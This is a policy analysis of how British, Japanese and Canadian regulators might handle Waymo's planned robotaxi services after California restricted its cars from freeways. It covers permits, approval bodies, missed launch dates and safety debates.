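The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as competent and careful human drivers, according to *Self driving vehicle consultation launched to help shape regulations*, from IoTA, a professional body for transport managers. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, the permit scheme runs as a pilot, and the VCA's listing serves much of the function that full authorisation under the Act will serve later.

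It is unclear how the standard would apply to a car that drives into a construction closure and hits nobody. Waymo has a strong case if officials compare crash rates, since Popa reports the company's claim that, over the same distance, its cars are involved in 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers are. Looking at conduct would weaken that case, because a careful and competent driver does not steer between cones into a lane where people are working, and a learner who did so on a British driving test would fail even without hitting anything.

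A sensible regulator would probably want both crash rates and observations of how the cars drive. Crash rates cover all the situations the cars encounter, including those nobody thought to test, but they take a long time to reveal rare and dangerous behavior. Observation can reveal that behavior before anyone is hurt.

Some groups want a stricter test. Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* argues that driverless cars must outdo the safest human drivers "all the time", a standard that Waymo's cars did not meet on Route 101. It also asks for testing in phases. The charity does credit autonomous cars with putting vulnerable road users first, for example by being ready to stop for a pedestrian who has no right of way.

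### Could Britain close only the motorways to Waymo?

The California DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit but still allowed it to drive on city streets. Britain could probably do the same, though through a different process.

The simplest time to restrict which roads the service uses is before launch. A permit covers a stated area and can carry conditions, so the DVSA could grant one that excludes motorways or roads above a certain speed. The VCA could also limit its assessment to the streets where Waymo intends to operate.

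After launch, the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit, and needs no other ground if the permit holder agrees. This could matter for Waymo, which has repeatedly taken its cars off a type of road before anyone publicly ordered it to.

Under the draft regulations, the transport secretary needed specific grounds to vary a permit without the holder's agreement. These included a breach of a permit condition, a broken undertaking, a false statement in the application, and a traffic infraction that the transport secretary considers serious or repeated. Another ground, which closely fits the November events, was that several vehicles under the same permit had committed the same or similar infractions. Broadly, a self-driving car commits a traffic infraction when it does something that a human driver would be prosecuted or penalised for. If three Waymo cars drove past the signs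 into a closed lane of the M4, the transport secretary would very likely have grounds to vary the permit, and the variation could be as narrow as a ban on motorways.

The draft grounds differ from California's in two ways. The DMV acted on a finding of "imminent hazard", a judgement about present danger. The British grounds quoted here concern something the company or its cars have already done wrong, which officials may need longer to establish than a present danger. The infractions must also involve vehicles covered by the British permit, so events near Burlingame could not by themselves justify restricting a Waymo permit in London, though officials could ask about them before granting one.

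TfL could not impose a motorway ban. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, quotes Calderato telling the London Assembly's transport committee that TfL cannot attach conditions to a permit that it does not issue, and that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". Wright thinks TfL may be able to negotiate terms, such as limits on numbers or areas, in return for its consent, but says it is still unclear how enforceable they would be. If the DVSA agreed, it could copy such terms into the permit as conditions, and a breach would then be a ground for suspension.

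When the rest of the Act comes into force, the government will gain a separate power to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation of the vehicle itself. It could then act against a software fault in every British city at once, instead of permit by permit.

### Waymo's missed date

Waymo said in October 2025 that it would bring driverless rides to London. Popa reports that the company planned to start a pilot with passengers in April 2026 and a commercial service in September.

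By April, Waymo's cars had been driving themselves in London for only a few weeks, with a person still in the driver's seat, according to Black Country Radio's *Autonomous robo taxis now driving themselves on British streets*, which carries a Sky News report. Safety drivers had driven the cars manually since the previous autumn, covering tens of thousands of miles that Waymo used to train its software in a simulated London.

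No commercial service had started by the end of September. None of the three approvals was complete by late August, and Wright reported on 15 October that neither Waymo nor the other two prospective operators had submitted a formal application to the DVSA. The other two are Wayve, a British company working with Uber, and Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft that is working with China's Baidu. In July, techUK (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had referred to pilot applications "now under consideration", but it may have meant the discussions that come before a formal application. Wright's account is later and more specific, so it is the better guide.

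| Date | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Government target for robotaxi services in London | Missed |
| April 2026 | Waymo's pilot with passengers | Waymo was testing with a person in the driver's seat |
| 15 May 2026 | Permit scheme opens | Opened |
| September 2026 | Waymo's commercial service | Missed |
| Second half of 2027 | Automated Vehicles Act fully in force | Still planned |

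In the first half of September, Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. Waymo could evidently launch in new cities, and something specific to London was delaying the service there.

People disagree about what caused the delay. In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) writes that anonymous sources in the Financial Times had blamed TfL for refusing to produce the guidelines companies needed. After two weeks of interviews with TfL insiders, companies and researchers, Kersley found that the causes were more complicated and included infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle involving the Green Party at City Hall. Wright adds a national cause. Keir Starmer's government was enthusiastic about robotaxis, but Andy Burnham's team seems to have been uneasy about the pace.

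All of this happened before the freeway restriction, so the November events did not cause the delay. No report of an application, a listing or a permit for Waymo in London has appeared since. Even a prompt application would now delay the launch until 2027 unless TfL chose to reply early. For example, if the DVSA had received a complete application on 1 December and asked for TfL's consent the same day, TfL could have taken until 11 January to reply, and the agencies' assessments would probably take longer.

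The pause could still lengthen the delay. The VCA will want to know whether the software in the London cars is related to the software that drove into the closure near Burlingame, and Waymo may not be able to answer fully until it finishes its own investigation. TfL had not published its guidance by mid-October, so it still had time to add questions about roadworks and police directions. Both effects are guesses based on how the process works, and neither the agencies nor TfL have announced anything like them.

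### Why Wayve's cars carry a driver

Uber and Wayve launched a robotaxi service in London on 3 September 2026, carrying paying passengers in cars that Wayve's software drives. The service is not driverless, and Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene.

The service is very small. Kersley counted 12 cars at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers in London. Transport for London has approved up to 15 cars.

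Wayve's cars carry a driver because TfL licensed them as private hire vehicles, under the same law as any other Uber, as Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). That law requires a licensed driver to sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the car throughout the journey, even if it drives into roadworks while the software is driving.

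Popa calls the reason legal rather than technical, which is true but incomplete. Wayve and Uber could have applied for an automated passenger services permit, which had been available since May and allows trials with or without a safety driver. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of that process when their service opened. Their private hire licence requires a driver in the car, but the software may not be able to manage without one either. Wayve may have chosen the older route because it was quicker, because its system was not ready for the VCA's assessment, or both.

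Auto Express explained in an earlier article on Waymo's London plans that the operator of a driverless service is liable, not the passenger. A company that applies for a driverless permit therefore accepts a risk that Wayve's drivers now carry in part. A finding of imminent hazard against Waymo in California makes that risk easier to picture, for insurers as well as for the company.

### The London Assembly's report

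On 12 October, a month before the freeway restriction, the London Assembly Transport Committee published *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the most thorough British examination of the subject so far. The committee concluded that it had not heard enough evidence to persuade it that London should welcome robotaxi services.

Witnesses described the road danger from vehicles that hesitate and make unexpected manoeuvres. The committee also doubted the operators' safety figures, because they come from studies in American cities and may not hold on London's complicated road network. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the companies' claims. His evidence is valuable because he had to manage the streets where they operated, but his agency had little legal power over the robotaxis, which may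 have biased him.

The committee knew about the dispute over figures before its June hearing on the subject. The London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs* sets out the sceptics' argument that comparisons between human and autonomous driving are often not like for like, and that autonomous vehicles have not driven enough miles to settle the matter.

The committee heard of "disjointed interactions" between the cars and emergency crews. It was not convinced by the operators' proposals for passengers who suffer an assault or a medical emergency during a ride. It wants TfL's guidance to require clear plans for dealing with emergency services and for sharing data. The committee made these recommendations before a Waymo car tried to pass the police on Interstate 280, and they would cover that kind of failure.

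The committee's strongest complaint is that TfL has too little control. The government permits testing on London's roads without TfL having any say. It also grants the operating permit, monitors the service and enforces the rules, while TfL gives or refuses its consent once. Yet TfL licenses every ordinary taxi and minicab in the city. The committee wants ministers to let TfL issue and withdraw the permits and limit fleet sizes when the full rules arrive in 2027.

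EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), drawing on a Guardian report of 1 November, says the mayor, Sadiq Khan, is lobbying for more powers for TfL and has raised the possibility of a cap. He cited congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods. He did not cite motorway safety, and the report appeared before California restricted Waymo.

A good argument for keeping the power with the national government is that a fault in driving software affects every city where the cars run, and one agency with specialist engineers is more likely to find it than dozens of local councils. But congestion and the use of kerb space differ from street to street, and TfL knows London's streets better than the DVSA does. Dividing the work, so that the government judges the vehicle and TfL controls how many cars operate and where, would answer most of the committee's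 objections. National agencies would still make California's kind of decision, about whether the software can cope with a type of road.

YouGov surveyed 1,053 Londoners for the committee in June and found that 42 percent opposed introducing autonomous passenger vehicles and 29 percent supported it. Safety and technical failure were the main worries. The survey took place five months before the freeway pause, and no later poll is available to show whether the pause changed opinion.

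### The case for speed, and the sceptics

The government argues for automated passenger services on grounds of both safety and economic growth. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, an April statement to Parliament, transport minister Lightwood (2026) called them "one of the most significant transport innovations of our generation" and promised independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement. EconoTimes reports a Department for Transport projection that the pilots could add billions of pounds to the economy and support thousands of jobs by 2035.

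There is also a case for starting soon on safety grounds alone. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay allows injuries that they would have prevented. A small pilot with short permits limits the harm if they turn out not to be safer. It also produces evidence from London, so on this view the committee's objection that US results may not transfer is a reason to run the pilot.

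Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing critic of driverless cars, rejects most of this. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) mocks transport secretary Heidi Alexander's claim that the technology would create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade, pointing out that thousands of drivers would lose theirs. He writes that companies see London as a test for the rest of Europe and that ministers like the thought of leading the world.

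Wolmar argues that the companies define safety far too narrowly, as avoiding collisions. Travelling by car is more dangerous than travelling by public transport, so a robotaxi that draws people away from buses and trains exposes them to more risk, even if it beats the average human driver. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how many passengers would otherwise have taken the bus and how many would have taken a minicab, and Wolmar gives no figures for that.

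Wolmar also predicts that the cars will not work in central London. Outside Holborn underground station, hundreds of people cross the road all day, and a car that yields to each of them would never get through. While cycling, he overtook a test car that was stuck in a one-way street because its software could not determine whether a parking car was an obstacle. He also expects Londoners to play pranks, such as standing in front of the cars or putting cones on their roofs.

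Wolmar complains of cars that stop unnecessarily, whereas the California DMV acted against cars that failed to stop. A single system can have both faults, and correcting one may aggravate the other. Waymo's cars will block London's streets if the software treats every stray cone as a closure, and will drive among road workers if it gives cones too little weight. The approving agencies will have to check for both faults, and Waymo's fix for the American problem could make its cars more hesitant in London.

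Others object mainly on behalf of drivers. In *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, GMB London welcomes the committee's call for a transition plan with retraining, and wants work on it to begin before the cars arrive. In the same statement, Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, says London must not be afraid to refuse robotaxis if they cannot meet all Londoners' needs. The national Labour government set up the scheme, so the disagreement over pace exists within Labour as well as between parties.

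### Roadworks and police on London's streets

Waymo's supporters could reasonably say that a motorway problem matters little in London. The M1 and the M4 stop short of the centre, the M25 circles the city, and a robotaxi could work in inner London without using any of them. Speeds are also much lower. Many inner London streets have a limit of 20 miles an hour, and a car at 65 carries more than ten times the kinetic energy of the same car at 20 and needs far more room to stop. Supporters could also point out that the California DMV left Waymo's city service running.

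The cars failed to respect a construction closure and a police instruction, but they did not fail at motorway driving in general. Construction closures and police instructions are also common on London's streets. Water and gas companies dig up narrow roads, and temporary lights or a worker turning a stop/go board control the traffic past the works. Police close streets for crashes, demonstrations and state visits. Workers and pedestrians are often within arm's length of the traffic.

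Whether the American problem would occur in London depends on its cause. Waymo's June recall report described two faults. One, a failure to recognise construction zones, could lead to the same mistake in Camden as in Burlingame. The other, giving too much weight to other freeway hazards, is less likely on a street where traffic moves at 20 miles an hour and stopping is seldom dangerous. Nobody outside Waymo and the DMV knows which fault, if either, caused the problem in November.

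Waymo's difficulty with police has less to do with speed, as the car that crossed police tape on a Phoenix street showed. Wolmar mentions an incident involving ambulances during the current London tests. An officer on foot waving traffic into the wrong lane at a London junction is harder for software to interpret than a patrol car weaving across a freeway, because gestures vary and other people on the pavement are waving too. British drivers who ignore a police officer directing traffic commit an offence, so a car that did the same could endanger its operator's permit.

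Signs, cones and road layouts differ between the United States and Britain, and Waymo has been training its software on British ones. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the company's good American record as irrelevant to London while treating its American failures as decisive. The failures still deserve attention because the incursion near Burlingame came after Waymo's June remedy. British officials therefore have grounds to ask for test results as well as an assurance that the company has updated the software.

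There is still little evidence from London. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...* (O'Malley, 2026) describes a collision between a Waymo car and a motorbike on the Old Kent Road on 27 June, as the car left a queue of traffic to turn right. One collision cannot prove that the technology is dangerous, though many people online took it as proof. This is especially so because the car was being tested and the person in the driver's seat may have been steering.

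Waymo's London tests could produce much better evidence. Whenever a test car meets roadworks or a police officer directing traffic, either the software handles the situation or the person at the wheel takes over, and Waymo can count both outcomes. If TfL asked for those counts in its guidance, it could use results from London's streets to assess the skills that the California DMV found lacking, before any car there carried a passenger without a driver.

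## Japan and the planned Tokyo service

Waymo plans to open a driverless taxi service in Tokyo in 2027 but has not named a month, so it has not missed a date there, as it has in London. Japan's transport ministry, the police, Toyota and Waymo's two local partners have made no known public comment on the freeway pause since 17 November 2026, and none of them is known to have changed the timetable.

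Japanese officials may have had no reason to comment on the pause, because Waymo's cars in Tokyo have safety drivers and the company has no driverless service there to restrict. Everything known about the planned service dates from before the pause.

### The agreement of September 2026

Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, a post of 14 September 2026, announced an agreement with Nihon Kotsu, a Tokyo taxi company, and GO, which runs a taxi-hailing app. The three companies agreed "to prepare for the commercial launch" of a driverless service, which is weaker than a promise to launch one. The launch date depends on approval from national and local authorities, and on Waymo finishing validation of its technology and the three companies' joint operations. Waymo can therefore delay the launch without breaking any promise if its engineers decide that the November incidents call for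 more testing.

The service would start with a small fleet and grow gradually to about 100 cars in "key Tokyo neighborhoods", which the post does not name. Passengers would book through GO's app or Waymo's. According to Qing Shan (2026), a Chinese report on the Tokyo announcement, GO designs the passenger experience, Waymo supplies the driving system and fleet-management software, and Nihon Kotsu runs daily operations, depots and local customer support.

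The companies have run trials since April 2025 in seven of the wards, or municipalities, that make up Tokyo's core, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. According to The Robot Report, the seven are Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chuo, Shinagawa and Koto, and Nihon Kotsu drivers at first drove the cars by hand so that Waymo's engineers could study local traffic. By the end of March 2026, the cars were driving themselves with Nihon Kotsu crew behind the wheel, Waymo told Japanese motoring journalists at an event in Tokyo.

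In mid-September, Waymo's cars in Tokyo still had human drivers on board. The company has well over a year of experience on the city's streets, but only part of it shows how the software drives there, and none of it yet shows how the service performs without a human driver.

### Toyota's cars

On 30 October, twelve days before the California order, Toyota and Waymo announced further plans for Japan. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026), a story by the news agency Jiji Press, reported that Toyota would launch the country's first driverless taxis in 2027. Toyota (2026) is more cautious, saying that the two companies will "begin initial operations to test and validate" a fleet of bZ4X electric cars in Japan that year, with Britain and other markets to follow. Toyota could meet that commitment by running test cars without taking any public passengers.

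Toyota will build the cars at its Takaoka plant in Aichi prefecture and fit Waymo's sensors and computers there. News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027* reports that the companies will consider the first service areas and the operating conditions in the coming months. Those conditions would determine whether the cars use expressways, so Toyota and Waymo were due to discuss expressway use just as California took Waymo's cars off its freeways.

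The Tokyo agreement does not depend on the bZ4X. Waymo sent Jaguar I-Paces to Tokyo in 2025, and in the United States that model carries the fifth-generation driving system, which Waymo recalled in June over construction zones. The September post does not identify which model or driving-system generation Waymo will use at launch. If Waymo opens with Jaguars and later adds Toyotas, the authorities will have to assess two vehicles, and evidence of how one handles roadworks may not fully apply to the other.

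### Three approvals

Japan has allowed Level 4 driving on public roads since April 2023, when an amendment to its Road Traffic Act took effect. A driverless taxi service needs approval under three laws.

The first approval is for the car. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (the transport ministry) checks that the automated driving system meets national safety standards and sets the conditions in which it may drive, in effect its operational design domain. Later software updates that could affect the car's compliance also need the ministry's permission, so Waymo might not be able to send a new work-zone fix to Tokyo as quickly as to Phoenix.

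Next, the operator needs a permit to run the car with no driver. In Tokyo, the Metropolitan Public Safety Commission, a civilian board that oversees the city's police, issues the permit, and the police handle the application. The operator submits a plan covering where and when the cars will run and who will watch over them. The commission must find that the plan stays within the ministry's conditions and will not seriously obstruct other traffic. It must also find that the service will improve the convenience or welfare of local residents, a test that California's permit rules don't include. Before deciding, it asks for the views of the transport minister and the heads of the municipalities on the route, including ward mayors, who can object but cannot veto the permit.

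The last approval is for carrying paying passengers, which the transport ministry regulates under ordinary taxi law. Nihon Kotsu already holds a taxi licence, but it would have to include the driverless cars in its licensed business and assign staff to handle a driver's other duties, such as helping passengers after a breakdown. Those staff may work remotely.

| Approval | Who grants it | Who can restrict or suspend it |
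|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and driving system | Transport ministry | Transport ministry, through repair orders, temporary limits on use and recalls |
| Driverless operation | Metropolitan Public Safety Commission | The commission, for up to six months or permanently; a police station chief, provisionally, in some cases |
| Carriage of passengers for a fare | Transport ministry | Transport ministry, for up to six months or permanently |

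Japan could copy California's freeway restriction in at least two ways. When the ministry orders repairs to a car that fails the safety standards, it may limit the roads the car uses until the owner has fixed it. The commission can attach conditions to its permit, and could also approve an initial plan without expressways. As in Britain, both bodies could ask about what happened near Burlingame before granting a permit, but neither could suspend one merely because of it.

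Waymo's plan for Tokyo, described in Toyo Keizai as Japan's first commercial use of Level 4 (Ishii, 2026), would be the first for taxis, but small shuttles came earlier. In May 2023 the town of Eiheiji, in Fukui prefecture, began carrying passengers at Level 4 in electric carts that follow a guide line along a former railway at about the speed of a bicycle. That October a cart touched a parked bicycle. No passenger was hurt, but the service stopped until March 2024 while engineers corrected the recognition software, which had not been trained to identify a bicycle from that angle.

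The shuttle in the small town of Eiheiji stopped running for more than four months after a minor collision at walking pace, whereas Waymo returned to American freeways about two months after seven of its cars drove through an active work zone. If Tokyo's authorities expect similar caution to Eiheiji's, a single car entering a work zone in the first weeks could shut the service down for months. However, one small town's shuttle is weak evidence of how Tokyo would treat a large taxi fleet.

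Eiheiji's review took about 11 months, and the government has since said it wants to cut reviews to two months. To open in 2027, Waymo and Nihon Kotsu would have to apply by the end of January if their review took 11 months, or by the end of October if it took two. In September the companies were still working with ministries "to secure the necessary permits and licenses", and they have not announced any approval since.

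### Wayve's trial

A company that keeps a driver in the car can start much sooner. Wayve, the British firm whose software drives Uber's small London fleet, planned to start a trial service in Tokyo by the end of 2026, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026). If the Tokyo cars carry a safety driver, as the London ones do, Wayve will not need the commission's permit for driverless operation, because a licensed person is still responsible for the driving.

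Wayve could therefore be carrying passengers in Tokyo before Waymo is. But a Wayve trial with a safety driver would only match Waymo technically, because Waymo's Tokyo cars have been driving themselves under supervision since at least March. Getting the commission's permit is the harder step for both companies, and the freeway pause affects that step.

### Roadworks, police and ambulances

Japan requires an automated driving system to obey traffic law and avoid endangering others within its approved conditions, and to detect when it is outside them and stop the car safely. No Japanese rule is known to set a pass mark for construction zones, such as a number of closures that a car must handle correctly.

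Waymo could include roadworks in the approved conditions and show that its cars get past them properly, or exclude them and show that its cars always notice them in time to stop. Even if roadworks were excluded, the cars would still have to detect them, and Waymo's June recall report named failure to do so as one of the two faults. The commission also has to consider that a taxi that stops at every closure would obstruct other traffic.

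The rules are more specific about police and emergency services. An operator must appoint a supervisor, either in the car or at a remote monitoring centre. If the automated driving ends during a trip, the supervisor must make sure the car follows police directions and makes way for emergency vehicles. After a crash, the operator must call for help, send someone to the scene and inform the police. An applicant must explain how its staff will do all this. The commission oversees the city's police, so the people judging the plan will know a good deal about traffic control.

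These duties might not have prevented the incident on Interstate 280. A remote supervisor can help a car that has stopped or signalled for assistance, but the car in San Francisco seems to have done neither and tried to drive around the police car. Tokyo's commission would have to ask how the software recognises a police instruction, as well as how quickly a remote supervisor responds.

Tokyo also posts private security guards at even minor roadworks, which is mostly not done at American closures. The guards direct traffic with flags or, after dark, lighted batons. Unlike police officers, they have no legal power to command drivers, but drivers nearly always follow them because the guards can see whether the single open lane is clear. Driving software therefore has to follow the guards' unofficial signals without obeying everyone who holds a baton. Waymo's trial cars must have passed a great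 many of these guards by now, but the company has not published a count of how often the safety driver had to take over, which would be the most useful evidence it could offer.

In July, Ishii (2026) reported in Toyo Keizai that a Waymo car dealt with congestion and roadworks without difficulty on a test ride in Silicon Valley. The article also listed the freeway halt then in force among the service's drawbacks, along with price and technical problems, so Japanese readers knew about the freeway trouble months before the Tokyo agreement. The test ride is weak evidence, because a car that mishandles one closure in several hundred would still impress almost every journalist who takes a single trip.

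Waymo relies on its overall record instead. In its September post, it says the service is "over 15 times safer than human drivers". In the Japanese version of Toyota's release, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov puts the figure at up to 20 times for serious injuries. A twentyfold reduction is the same as 95 percent fewer, which is the claim Waymo already makes in America. The comparison is with American drivers. Japan's road death rate per head is about a fifth of the American one, though the gap is smaller per kilometre driven because Americans drive more. The average driver is still safer in Tokyo than in Phoenix, so Waymo's multiple will probably be smaller there.

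### A taxi to Haneda

A ban on expressways would make the service less useful for trips such as the roughly 20-kilometre drive from Tokyo Station to Haneda, the closer of the capital's two main airports. Taxis usually take the Metropolitan Expressway, a network of toll roads that runs largely on viaducts above the city, but they can also use ordinary main roads such as National Route 15 and Ring Road 8.

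The trip takes 24 minutes by expressway at an average of 50 kilometres an hour, and an hour on ordinary roads at 20 kilometres an hour. These speeds are illustrative, and the difference is much smaller at two in the morning. During the day, many passengers would find the train faster than a taxi on ordinary roads and far cheaper than a taxi by either route.

Waymo's September post mentions neither expressways nor airports. Haneda Airport is in Ota ward, outside the seven trial wards, so Waymo would have to extend its area to serve the airport even without using expressways. Ota's mayor would then have a say in the commission's review. Narita, the other main airport, is in a different prefecture with its own public safety commission, and is so far out that few people would go there by ordinary roads.

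Waymo has also opened most of its services without freeways. It used them in only five of its 13 American operating areas, Aguilar Prieto reported. In Phoenix, Waymo carried the public in driverless cars for about five years before offering them freeway rides. A service for central Tokyo could open the same way, so the pause gives little reason to expect that expressways alone would delay it.

GO's app makes it easier for Waymo to operate in Tokyo without using expressways. GO's president, Hiroshi Nakajima, says in Waymo's post that users will be able to call both conventional taxis and Waymo's cars through the app. GO could send a human driver who takes the expressway for a trip to Haneda, and a Waymo for a ride across Shibuya. The Haneda fare might then still go to Nihon Kotsu, whereas Waymo loses such trips to competitors in cities where passengers use only its own app.

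Tokyo's expressways would be a difficult place for Waymo to resume freeway driving. The Metropolitan Expressway has tight curves, short merging lanes and long stretches with hardly any shoulder, so a car whose software can't handle a situation often has nowhere safe to stop. Part of the Haneda line has been under reconstruction since 2016. But speed limits are lower than on American freeways, commonly 60 kilometres an hour, which gives the software more time to react. On balance, Waymo would be unwise to ask to use these roads before it has satisfied the California DMV about construction zones, and the ministry would have good grounds to refuse if it did.

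The November failures matter more for ordinary streets at night. In its post, Waymo invites readers to imagine calling a car after the subways have closed. Tokyo does much of its road maintenance during those hours because traffic is light.

### The driver shortage and the objections

The main local argument for the service is that Japan is running short of taxi drivers. Teeling (2026) gives this as the service's purpose in *Tokyo is set to become the first Japanese city with self-driving taxis*. The number of taxi drivers in Japan fell from roughly 290,000 in 2019 to 230,000 in 2023, and many of those who remain are close to retirement. The argument may also matter legally, since the commission has to find that a driverless service benefits residents.

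A hundred cars would make little difference to the driver shortage. Tokyo drivers commonly work very long shifts on alternate days, about 12 a month, so keeping one taxi on the road around the clock takes two or three people. A fleet of 100 driverless cars would replace about 250 drivers, less than half a percent of the national fall in driver numbers, and would still need staff to monitor, clean and charge the cars. In Waymo's post, Nihon Kotsu's president, Yasuharu Wakabayashi, speaks of "future driver shortages", which more accurately describes what the plan could address. The first cars would be useful mainly as a trial for a larger fleet. If so, a delay of some months to fix how the cars handle roadworks would affect passengers very little.

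The government also has reasons to keep to the date. It aims to have autonomous vehicles running in more than 100 places by 2027, according to Automotive World's *TIER IV and Newmo partner on made-in-Japan robotaxi service*. In January, Mai Niizoe, a researcher in Tokyo, thought the government probably wanted to see the country's first real robotaxis by then, according to Malay Mail (2026), citing The Japan Times. The same report described Japan as more cautious than China or the United States. A ministry with a target to meet may be less inclined to delay a well-known applicant, so it is good that the police commission decides separately.

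Kunisawa (2026), in a column for the car magazine Best Car, argued on the day of Toyota's announcement that the biggest obstacle to driverless taxis in Japan is not technology, and that better engineering alone will not overcome it. If so, the freeway pause has added a technical problem to a plan that already faced harder, non-technical ones.

Taxi drivers have the most obvious reason to object. Most earn a share of their fares, and late-night trips are among the best paid because trains have stopped and a surcharge applies. Waymo is advertising to these late-night passengers. Ishii reports that fares will stay as they are, so Waymo should not undercut drivers on price, but it could still take passengers from them during their most profitable hours.

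For years, Japan's taxi companies resisted services in which private motorists carry passengers in their own cars. When Japan allowed a limited version in April 2024, it put taxi companies in charge. Waymo has accepted a similar arrangement by working through Nihon Kotsu, which should soften the industry's opposition, at least among companies that hope for a partnership of their own. But if a driverless car bearing Nihon Kotsu's name hit road workers in Minato, the company would have to answer to the ministry that licenses its entire taxi business. Nihon Kotsu therefore has a strong interest in seeing Waymo's evidence on construction zones before the first car runs with no one inside, whether or not any official asks for it.

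## Canada and the planned Toronto service

Waymo announced on 16 October 2026 that Toronto would be its first Canadian city, less than four weeks before the California DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways. The company does not plan to carry passengers in Toronto until 2028, and its cars there will have a person in the driver's seat until then.

The freeway pause therefore did not stop anything in Canada. Waymo continues to test with a specialist behind the wheel, even on American freeways, and plans to test the same way in Toronto.

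### The date of the service

Reports give different timetables. The Canadian Press' *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026) describes a first phase of street mapping and test runs with a driver from autumn 2026, and the first passengers in 2028. The blogger Herger (2026), in *Waymo Comes to Toronto*, expects a service in 2027. McGrath (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Can the city learn from past mistakes?*, an analysis for Ontario's public broadcaster TVO, gives 2028 for paid service but says test drives start only "next year".

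The Toronto service is planned for 2028, according to The Canadian Press, McGrath, Nichols (2026) in *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto, but with human drivers*, and Casaletto (2026) in *Waymo eyes Toronto launch in 2028. Here's what to know*. Only Herger gives 2027.

Waymo began work in Toronto in autumn 2026. On its Canadian web page, it promised cars on the streets "in the coming days", according to Vorano (2026) in *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch*. MobileSyrup's *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries* (2026) reported in early November that residents had started to see them. McGrath may have meant a later stage, in which the software drives and a specialist supervises. Vorano writes that people will first drive the cars by hand to build maps, so supervised tests of the software could well not begin until 2027.

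Waymo has not announced an opening date, a fleet size or a service area, according to EconoTimes' *Ontario Clears Waymo for Toronto Robotaxi Testing Ahead of 2028 Goal* (2026). Waymo's local partner is Element Fleet Management, a Toronto company that will handle maintenance and customer service.

### How Ontario's pilot works

In Canada, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, and the provinces decide which drivers and vehicles are allowed on the roads. Ontario has run a pilot for automated vehicles since 2016. The pilot's regulation, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 306/15* (2015), bans these vehicles from public roads except in approved tests. The province's Registrar of Motor Vehicles approves each participant and may attach any conditions.

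Only a vehicle's owner can apply, and the owner must be either its manufacturer or the company that converted it for automated driving. Waymo is starting in Toronto with converted Jaguars, so Waymo, not Element, must own the cars. It must also insure each one for at least 5 million Canadian dollars.

The law treats anyone in the driver's seat as the driver, even when the software is driving. That person must stay in the seat and monitor the car throughout.

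To test without a driver, Waymo would have to file a full new application. The Government of Ontario's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* lists the extra conditions. The company must declare that its technology is safe and effective based on earlier testing, and the ministry may ask for proof. It must state the operational design domain, monitor the car remotely and explain how it would bring the car to a safe stop. It must also accept full liability. McGrath writes that the pilot already puts full liability on Waymo, but the ministry lists this as a condition of driverless testing, which Waymo has not begun in Toronto.

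Before driverless tests start, the company must also give the ministry, the city clerk, the police and other emergency services a written plan covering the situations that Waymo's cars failed to handle in California in November. According to the City of Toronto's *Testing Automated Vehicles in Toronto*, the plan must explain how the car will deal with police and emergency vehicles and "how the vehicle will react to construction zones". The city's published guidelines on what the plan should contain are optional.

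This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the plan only explains how the cars are supposed to behave. Waymo could have written a good one on 4 November, the day before the incursion near Burlingame. The published conditions do not require a test at a real or simulated closure. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Guide* (2023) tells applicants to allow 5 to 10 business days for a review, which is enough time to read documents but hardly enough to examine a driving system. The ministry could take longer over an application as prominent as Waymo's.

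The Registrar's power to end a test is much stronger. He or she may revoke an approval if he or she believes that testing "has not been or will not be conducted safely", and the revocation takes effect on the day Waymo receives the notice in person. The regulation does not provide for a hearing first. It also does not limit the evidence to local events, as Britain's draft grounds for restricting a permit do, so the Registrar could in principle act on what happened in California. Revoking approval for tests with a driver would be hard to justify, though, because California still allows those on its freeways.

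Banning only freeways is less straightforward once tests are under way. The regulation provides for conditions at the time of approval and for revocation, but it does not expressly allow the removal of one type of road from an existing approval. Excluding freeways from the start is simpler, because a company needs the ministry's advance approval to test driverless cars on a provincial highway. Ontario can therefore allow tests on city streets but not on its freeways, while Arizona and Florida have no procedure for doing so.

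### A pilot that ends before the service starts

The pilot permits driving "only for testing purposes" and does not mention fares. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation (2021) proposed letting vehicles with manufacturer plates, the special licence plates that many test vehicles use, transport goods and charge a fee. *Automated Vehicles Pilot Project* (2021), the consultation notice, records that the ministry dropped the whole package of proposals on 8 August 2025. The package also covered farm vehicles and other matters, so its failure does not show that the province opposes paid robotaxis. But it left the rules with no clear route from testing to running a taxi business.

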